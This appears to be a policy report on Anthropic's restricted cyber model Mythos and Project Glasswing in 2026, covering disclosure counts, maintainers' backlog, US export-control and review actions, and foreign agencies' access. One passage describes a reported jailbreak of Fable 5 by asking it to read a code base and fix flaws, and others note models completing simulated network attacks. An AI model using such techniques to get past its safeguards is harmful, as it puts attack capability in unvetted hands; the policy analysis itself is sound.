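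Most reported findings now go directly to maintainers without an independent check by the outside firms. This was true of 3,225 of the 5,087 findings reported, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The practice departs sharply from the general rule in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which is that a human researcher confirms each finding before it is sent. It also led to duplicate reports, and three of the dashboard's totals, including the number reported to maintainers, fell between October and November after Anthropic discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings.

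Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't reported. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports went out by that route. Duplicates and already known bugs account for some of the difference, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest.

### How many have maintainers fixed?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed these figures since April and is their most persistent critic. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers exploit, so it has some interest in telling customers that most new flaws can wait. His latest analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), starts from the 7,349 entries in the ledger. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, which leaves 5,276. Of those, 217 were fixed, 4,866 had reached maintainers but weren't yet marked fixed,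 and 193 were waiting to be sent to them.

The 5,276 include findings that no outside firm has checked, so Infosecurity Magazine (2026) wasn't quite right to describe them as validated. The only thing known about all 5,276 is that Anthropic hasn't marked them as duplicates or withdrawn them. The 217 are about 0.57 per cent of the 37,966 candidates, or 4.1 per cent of the 5,276, whereas the magazine put them at less than 0.5 per cent of everything found.

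The 0.57 per cent figure is a poor measure of repair because it includes flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers. The 4.1 per cent figure is better, but it counts even very recent reports as failures if the flaws haven't been fixed. According to the ledger, maintainers had received about 2,300 findings at the time of Garrity's September count and about 5,080 by November. More than half of the reports may therefore have been at most about two months old, which is within the usual 90-day deadline before publication.

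The ledger also seems to be missing fixes. It lists 217 patches, while the dashboard counts 629. Garrity found a similar gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 and the dashboard 421. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details, which could explain some of the gap. But the 421 patches were all in place by early September, and the ledger still listed only 217 two months later. Garrity suspected that Anthropic was compiling the ledger with AI and not reviewing it enough. The dashboard's count may also be wrong, because maintainers often patch without an announcement and Anthropic uses Claude to look for those patches. The true figure is probably closer to 629 than to 217.

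Even 629 patched findings are only 12 per cent of those reported. The count rose by 208 in the roughly ten weeks before 2 November, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to patch the other 4,458. That estimate is too pessimistic because many of those findings won't need a security fix, but it also leaves out new reports, which are arriving much faster than patches.

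Anthropic hadn't answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared. A month earlier, on 8 October, it had said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". This accounts for the unreported candidates, but maintainers also have thousands of reports that they haven't resolved because their own time is limited. Anthropic acknowledged that problem in May, when it wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

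AI could in principle relieve this shortage by writing the patches too. Shostack + Friends Blog argues that a model fit to develop software should be writing patches that work, and that today's models aren't. But Anthropic wrote in June that many of its partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches. Both could be true, because a partner's engineers know their own code and can correct a bad patch quickly, while a volunteer who receives one from outside has to work out what it would break.

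### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source projects. It leaves out partners' repairs to their own products, where Glasswing has probably done the most good. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes, more than the 217 in the ledger. Anthropic says Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

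Hardly anyone outside these companies can verify such claims. Anthropic said in May that it couldn't describe partners' findings in full without putting users at risk, and promised more detail once patches were widely installed. That was reasonable in May, but by August the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed for the first 10,000 flaws. That month, the host of the podcast Open Source Security (2026) interviewed Garrity and asked where all the flaws were.

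VulnCheck had tracked 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic by November, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026. The count must miss some of the partners' work. A company that finds a flaw with Mythos has no obligation to credit Anthropic in the public entry, and a cloud provider that repairs its own servers often publishes no entry at all, because its customers have nothing to install. The size of the undercount is unknown, but Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many flaws partners have fixed.

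Companies can also fix their own code quickly without a restricted model. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies repairing their own code instead of going through volunteers. That is a good reason to give code owners strong tools, but it doesn't show that anyone else had to go without them.

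There is almost no evidence on the last step, whether users install the fixes. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean users have installed it. A flaw in a web browser may disappear from most computers within days because browsers update themselves, but the same flaw in a hospital's scanner could remain for years.

### The curl maintainers' count

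The open-source project curl gives an unusually clear picture of what it is like to receive reports, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes what happens to them. A huge range of devices and programs use curl's tool and library for transferring data. Most of the reports come from people with no connection to Glasswing. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that their quality was higher than ever, but that he was spending almost all his days on them and the backlog took a mental toll.

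Mythos's first search of curl that spring produced five findings. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw. A community effort then found 18 more flaws, all of medium or low severity and one of them 25 years old, SecurityWeek reported in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

In late October, curl joined Anthropic's new OSS Scanner. Maintainers request a scan of their project and judge the results themselves. On 5 November, curl's maintainers received 45 reports of security flaws at once. In the final count, reported in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Infosecurity Magazine's figures for curl come from an earlier count, at 34 reports.

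Eleven per cent of the 45 reports described actual vulnerabilities, as claimed, but 41 pointed to something worth fixing. Stenberg thought them good reports that were "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". But the scanner had rated 44 of them as low-severity, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. He doesn't think Anthropic says which model the scanner runs on, so the result can't be counted against Mythos in particular. Still, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later findings were equally trivial.

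Curl is one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, and more serious flaws have been found in projects that get less scrutiny. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge certificates, which would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched the flaw. Anthropic's list also includes critical flaws in the chat server Rocket.Chat and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. A count of fixes gives each one equal weight, though fixing one flaw like these may be worth more than fixing hundreds of small bugs in curl.

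People also find many flaws in curl without Anthropic's help. The project's maintainers confirmed 81 in 2026, six of them from Anthropic's two batches. Stenberg expects that someone else would have found the 45 problems anyway, because many people now have capable models and the software to run them well.

### Were attackers kept out?

Mythos was worth keeping from attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks from start to finish. We need to establish whether the restriction denied attackers that ability, and for how long.

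An attacker could gain access to the model by stealing an approved user's account, bribing an employee or going through a contractor. Anthropic's progress reports of May, June and August give no figures for attempted or successful breaches of this kind, so they can't show that the restriction held. The risk grows with membership because an attacker needs only one careless member. By June, some 200 organisations had been offered access, each with its own staff and suppliers. Anthropic has the access logs and could publish a count of confirmed breaches without naming the members.

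An attacker could also wait for an equivalent model. Anthropic forecast in June that many rivals would have one within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That would be a head start of about 8 to 14 months from the April launch. By late June, OpenAI already had a model that reportedly beat Mythos 5 on one test of finding flaws, though it also gave that model only to approved users.

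Open-weight models put the firmest limit on the head start. Anthropic forecasts a lead of 6 to 12 months, but it has a stake in the answer, and its forecast doesn't separate open models from closed ones. Measuring the lag would require running both kinds on the same cyber tasks with equally good supporting software. Even a measured lag could overstate the safety margin, because an open model weaker than Mythos would still be dangerous if it could find some of the flaws that remain unpatched.

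If Anthropic's forecast is right and maintainers keep patching about three flaws a day, they will fix between 90 and 650 more before rivals catch up, leaving thousands of reported findings open. The time left looks much too short to work through the findings in open-source software, whatever partners have achieved in private.

Other people are already finding some of the same flaws, and attackers, who won't supply fixes, can find them too. In September, Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of those fixes may have been accidental, but *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes an OpenSSL flaw for which another company, AISLE, had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

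Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs he attributes to Anthropic, and in August he said that the number of exploited flaws across all software wasn't growing from year to year. He takes this as a sign of hype. The figures could also mean that Glasswing is working, with defenders fixing flaws before attackers can use them, or that attackers are using flaws nobody else has noticed yet.

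### A fairer comparison

Counting CVEs won't show whether members' software has become safer than non-members'. Epoch AI found a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations and attributed at least some of it to easier discovery. The 21 include Microsoft and Apple, which are named Glasswing partners, and Adobe and Samsung, which Anthropic didn't name at launch. Since most members are unnamed, outsiders can't tell whether Adobe or Samsung joined later. A member that searches harder will also disclose more flaws, so its software would look less safe even as it improved.

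A better test would have an independent team use one strong model to search for serious flaws in comparable products from members and non-members, in the versions customers run. If early access worked, the team should find fewer flaws in members' products than in non-members', and the gap should be wider than it was before April. The earlier gap matters because Anthropic picked important organisations, many of which probably had better security to begin with.

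The organisations that joined in June would make the best comparison group for the April members, since Anthropic judged both groups important enough to admit, but only eight weeks separate them. Anthropic could get better evidence from now on by admitting equally qualified applicants in random order whenever it has more than it can take at once. The evaluator would need the full membership list but could keep it confidential. Shared code would somewhat obscure the effect, because a non-member also benefits when a member fixes a library they both use.

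This would show whether Mythos helps the defenders who have it, but not whether keeping it from everyone else helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released it to everyone in April. The ledger's dated hashes could provide part of the answer. When attackers exploit a flaw in an open-source project and Anthropic later reveals the matching entry, anyone can see how long the company had known about the flaw. Many such cases after comparable open-weight models appear would mean that the head start had been wasted. This check works only for the 7,349 findings in the ledger, because Anthropic has published no hashes for the other 30,000.

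## How did the US government become a gatekeeper?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, it chose the members itself. By December the US government was helping to review every application for the top tier of Anthropic's programme. In the months between, the government had shut off two of Anthropic's models, approved the first users of Mythos 5 when that model returned, and reportedly approved the first users of a new OpenAI model. Officials did this through an executive order, a 2018 export-control statute and informal requests, without a new law from Congress.

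### April and May: the government wants access

None of the eleven partners that Anthropic named in April was a government agency, and the company was on bad terms with the largest agency, the Pentagon. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings had broken down. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) describes as usually reserved for foreign adversaries. By 29 April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around that label and use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

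The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assesses the risks of frontier models. But these agreements cover testing, and an agency that wanted to use the models to search its own networks for flaws would need a different kind of access. One such agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government systems.

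By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and the White House was weighing an executive order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plan, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo's *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*.

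### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. A model that reaches the test's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

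The order then calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give it access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with it to select the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a developer has a covered model ready on 1 September and the government takes the full period, the trusted partners would get the model on 1 October and the public would get it later. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start should last.

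Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power they hold under other laws. A company that the government leaves off a list of trusted partners can't sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

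The order tells CISA to give state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This would help organisations that Glasswing's selection test tended to miss, but the order provides no new money for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define a covered model, and that the whole arrangement has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

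### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the government used a different law. Anthropic had released Fable 5, its public model of the Mythos class, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring an "individually-validated license" until further notice for any export or transfer of the Mythos or Fable models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

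The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The person's location makes no difference. If a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 to debug a program, Anthropic's answer is an export to Canada under the letter's theory. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

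Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A billing address doesn't establish citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no specific reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a code base and fix any flaws. Such a request is dual-use, since a maintainer would ask for exactly the same thing. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said that the US government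 had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but outsiders had no government account to compare with its own.

The warning may have come from Amazon, a Glasswing partner of Anthropic's that runs one of the cloud platforms carrying the model. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and NSA reviewers. At a House hearing in July, a congresswoman asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had spoken to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, would neither confirm nor deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself,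 and pointed to the NIST centre as the office that does such work.

### Was the directive lawful?

Commerce cited two authorities. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS privately tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

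Both authorities apply to exports, so the case depends on whether a company exports anything when a foreign user types a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful, at least for users inside the United States. For those users, an export requires a "release" of technology or source code under the regulations. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 through the internet sees its replies but never its code, its architecture or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

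Commerce can respond that access does reveal some of the technology, because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process known as distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations still exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, so it is hard to see why distillation should count.

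Past practice also weakens Commerce's case. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 on which the cloud industry has relied. Under those opinions, using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

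Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter applied the same licence requirement to every foreign person in the world, including German hospitals as well as Chinese intelligence agencies. The firm calls that reach unprecedented.

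In a letter of 18 June, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act lays down for identifying emerging technologies. In July Kessler told Congress that Commerce letters of this kind don't need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licence applications. That may well be right, but the members had asked about a separate requirement in the statute.

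On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later but did not give up its interpretation of the law. That interpretation looks weak when applied to people who only use a model, though it would be much stronger for someone who handles the weights, such as an engineer at Anthropic.

### How the suspension ended

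The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic allowing it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said it was restoring access for "the approved set". Glasswing had about 200 members from more than 15 countries by then, so most of them were still waiting for access.

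Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off. Bringing back the more dangerous model first makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model, since they could check a short list of infrastructure companies but not the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable. For the next four days, only those on a government-approved list could use Mythos 5. The list was an exemption from a licence requirement. The June order also uses the term "trusted partners", but its voluntary framework didn't exist yet and had nothing to do with the list.

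Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to Baran, the letter relied on three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Customers could not have prevented the shutdown through their contracts, and they could not prevent another one that way.

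When Fable 5 returned, ordinary users faced new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would go to the older Opus 4.8 for a while, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also promised the government access to future models before release. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had disclaimed any power of preclearance under the new framework in an order.

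### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI received no such letter, as far as anyone has reported. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it had shown its new GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a "short-term step" and the best way to make the models more widely available within weeks.

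Accounts differ on what the government did with the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved them, and PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* attributes the approval to the White House. Approval implies that someone in government could reject a partner, whereas sharing the list leaves the choice to OpenAI. OpenAI's wording is vague enough to be consistent with approval.

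The preview had no legal basis beyond the request. The order's framework was not due for another five weeks, so OpenAI was following an unfinished procedure. It could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models for two weeks.

### Gold Eagle

The June order also told agencies to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House launched it, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days late. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official who said it would stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans and fixes. Engineers from industry and government would then confirm, rank and fix the flaws. This is a sensible focus, because Glasswing's own findings have piled up waiting to be confirmed and fixed.

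Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone can report a flaw, even anonymously, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to repair anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at launch the White House hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect the information it collected. The White House also declined to name the participating companies. The missing detail about protection is more worrying because a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for thieves.

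Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would instead put the White House in charge of a new requirement, explicit government approval of the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the story, which relied on two unnamed people. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

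Other summaries of the same story are more cautious. Quartz (2026) describes the administration as "moving to take control" and attributes the claim about Gold Eagle's role to one person. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* says future releases "could" require approval. CNBC's account of Gold Eagle also doesn't match the legal texts. The clearinghouse comes from section 2(d) of the order, which covers finding and fixing flaws, while the selection of trusted partners comes from section 3. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) treats them as separate tracks and says Gold Eagle doesn't alter the section 3 process.

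CNBC's sources may have been right that officials wanted to approve the lists but wrong about which body would do it. The denial also covered only releases, and a government can leave those alone and still decide who gets a model early. In August Anthropic said it was adding Glasswing members in collaboration with the US government, which shows that officials took part in the choice but not that they had a veto.

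### The unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained. The order classifies the test for covered models but not the framework, and outsiders had expected to read the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said the White House wasn't going to "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

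Officials went through the text with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* on the framework gives the fullest account, based on people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the text doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the government's 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every use, and employees have limited access to it. Several officials carry out the review instead of a single office. The framework says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

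The limit on employees could burden developers more than any other term, and perhaps do the most for safety. AI companies use unreleased models for their own work, and a month without the best one would slow them down. The limit would also cover a period when outsiders normally see nothing. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so most internal use would happen before the review began.

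Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, and whether any foreign government could. A power company that wanted to become one had no published criteria to consult and nowhere to apply.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports complaints from companies that were left out of the discussions. Those that publish open-weight models weren't sure whether they could submit one if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. If that happened, the framework would put open models at a disadvantage even though it officially leaves them alone.

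### How voluntary is it?

The White House describes its role as voluntary. The table shows the basis for each step and whether a developer could refuse.

| Step in 2026 | Authority | Could the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | The president's general authority over agencies | Yes |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export-control law | Only by winning in court |
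| GPT-5.6 preview, June | A government request | Formally, yes |
| Gold Eagle, July | Section 2(d) of the order | Yes |
| Review framework, August | Section 3 of the order | Formally, yes |
| Review of Specialized Access, from October | Anthropic's programme rules | Unclear |

The framework formally asks for cooperation, but the June directive showed what the alternative might look like. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the path in the June order, and that companies were now aware of this. A developer could challenge a letter like the June directive in court, perhaps successfully, but its product could be unavailable while the judge considered the case.

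The last row shows the part of the government's role that applicants can see. In its rules for the Cyber Verification Program, as of early December, Anthropic promises to review every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It describes no such joint review for the two lower tiers, which suit most security teams. It also doesn't say which agency takes part or what happens if the company and the agency disagree.

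### Should the government choose?

There is a good case for giving the state some part in admission. Anthropic can check a testing firm's registration and certificates, but the government may know that a foreign intelligence service is behind the firm. The government can also compare applications across developers to catch a front company that applies to OpenAI after Anthropic has refused it. It also doesn't sell the models, whereas a developer that picks early users decides which customers get an advantage over their rivals, and some of those customers are its own suppliers.

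Keeping the test secret is also defensible, because companies would find it harder to game a test they can't see. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, told Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies might game any benchmark that regulation relied on. Even while protesting against the June directive, Anthropic accepted the principle of state control, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

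Critics object that the process so far has lacked public rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, contrasts it with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published statute. In the United States the threshold is classified, and nobody outside the process can see the terms of access. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some critics who usually want less regulation agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told *Fortune* that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

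The government also has its own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds zero-days is valuable for both. Three days after the June order, Trump directed the national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA, which decides which models are covered, is therefore likely to be a keen user of them. Because the process is secret, outsiders can't rule out that the NSA would delay a release to keep a flaw for itself, though its interest in the models doesn't show that it would.

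RUSI is more concerned about capture, meaning that the state gains control over the companies. Each developer negotiates alone, without a common standard to cite. Because the Pentagon had recently labelled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic was in a poor position all summer to turn down a "voluntary" request from another department.

Vetting customers also does little about models the government can't control. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down". One benchmark doesn't show that Kimi K3 can build exploits as well as Mythos. But as open models get closer to Mythos's ability, each added week of review harms defenders more and hinders attackers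 less. Delays hurt defenders abroad the most, since allied governments don't know whether they count as trusted partners.

On balance, the case for state involvement is strongest at the top tier, where Anthropic has placed it, because applicants are few and one bad admission could be disastrous. The case is much weaker for deciding who may use a general product like Fable 5. The reasons for classifying the test also don't apply to the rest of the process, since an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning which office reviews an application, how long it has to decide or what kinds of organisation can become trusted partners.

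Even at the top tier, joint review makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a delay or refusal. A grid operator's testing team might apply for Specialized Access and hear nothing after three months. Without a target time, the team can't say its application is late, and it can't tell whether Anthropic or an agency is holding it up. If the application is refused, Anthropic can point to the government, and the government can say that it does not approve AI releases.

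## Which other governments and security bodies were included?

A government may want to test a restricted model, use it for defence, or help decide who else gets access. Testing the model to learn what an attacker with a similar one could do requires a few accounts for a limited time. Using it for defence means searching the government's own systems for flaws, which requires steady access for as long as the software keeps changing. A government can help decide who else is admitted without having access to the model itself.

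Several organisations outside the United States got to test or use restricted models in 2026. None is known to have had a say in who was admitted.

| Date in 2026 | Body | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 April | UK AI Security Institute | Testing Mythos Preview | Confirmed |
| Late May | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos, through Glasswing | Offered, terms unsettled |
| Early June | NATO | Mythos; purpose not stated | Reported |
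| Early June | Five Eyes governments | Mythos; purpose not stated | Unconfirmed, unnamed sources |
| Early June | Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | Defence, through Glasswing | Reported |
| 9 June | BT | Defence, through Glasswing | Confirmed |
| 10 September | ENISA | Testing Mythos 5 | Confirmed |
| 11 September | ENISA | Testing GPT-6 Astra | Reported |
| September | ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld, confirmed |
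| September | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5.1 | Withheld, reported |
| Date unclear | South Korean and Japanese governments | OpenAI's programme for governments | Reported |

### Britain tested first

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos before the April launch. As of 1 June, it was the only body outside the United States known to have had access to the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

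Early testing gave Britain information about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks that it couldn't have got from models on sale. In March the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, reported that no public model could finish a simulated attack on a company's network. The best got more than halfway, at about £65 an attempt (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The institute then tested Mythos on two simulated attacks of its own and found that the model could finish both. The NCSC's and the institute's tests may not be equally hard, but an agency that could examine only public models would probably have underestimated the danger.

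The institute could warn British hospitals about Mythos but couldn't share the model with them. Its knowledge also goes out of date with each release. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute didn't get the later Mythos 5.1.

### ENISA waited five months

ENISA advises the EU's member states and helps coordinate their cyber agencies. It had no access when Glasswing began. In late May, officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, went to San Francisco to negotiate with Anthropic. That weekend the company told the Commission it would let ENISA into Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

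ENISA had told the *Financial Times* that the terms were still being settled, but some news reports treated the offer as access. On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited the same newspaper as saying that ENISA had received the model. Mediafax reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the agency used Mythos. An agency that searches its own code with a hosted model has to send that code to the company that runs the model.

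The US directive of 12 June then restricted foreign access to the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) says this complicated the talks, and that foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. A day later, BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission said ENISA wouldn't get Mythos 5.1.

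The US lifted its controls on 30 June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks, so the controls can't explain the whole delay. Public accounts don't show how much of the extra wait was due to Anthropic, European conditions or fear of another directive. ENISA missed the first five months of a head start that Anthropic forecast would last 8 to 14 months.

The Commission's word "testing" is also ambiguous. ENISA could be measuring what the model can do, using it to search EU systems for flaws, or both. The Commission's statement covers only ENISA, so it doesn't show that any member state's own agency got the model.

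The European Commission had meanwhile published its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to make Europe less dependent on such negotiations. The plan contains nine measures and no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Its main item on access is a "European Blueprint", which the Commission will write with ENISA. The Blueprint is to include an easier route to access for eligible organisations and contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. It expects the EU's own capacity to evaluate models to be working in 2027, according to CADE's *European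 Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI*.

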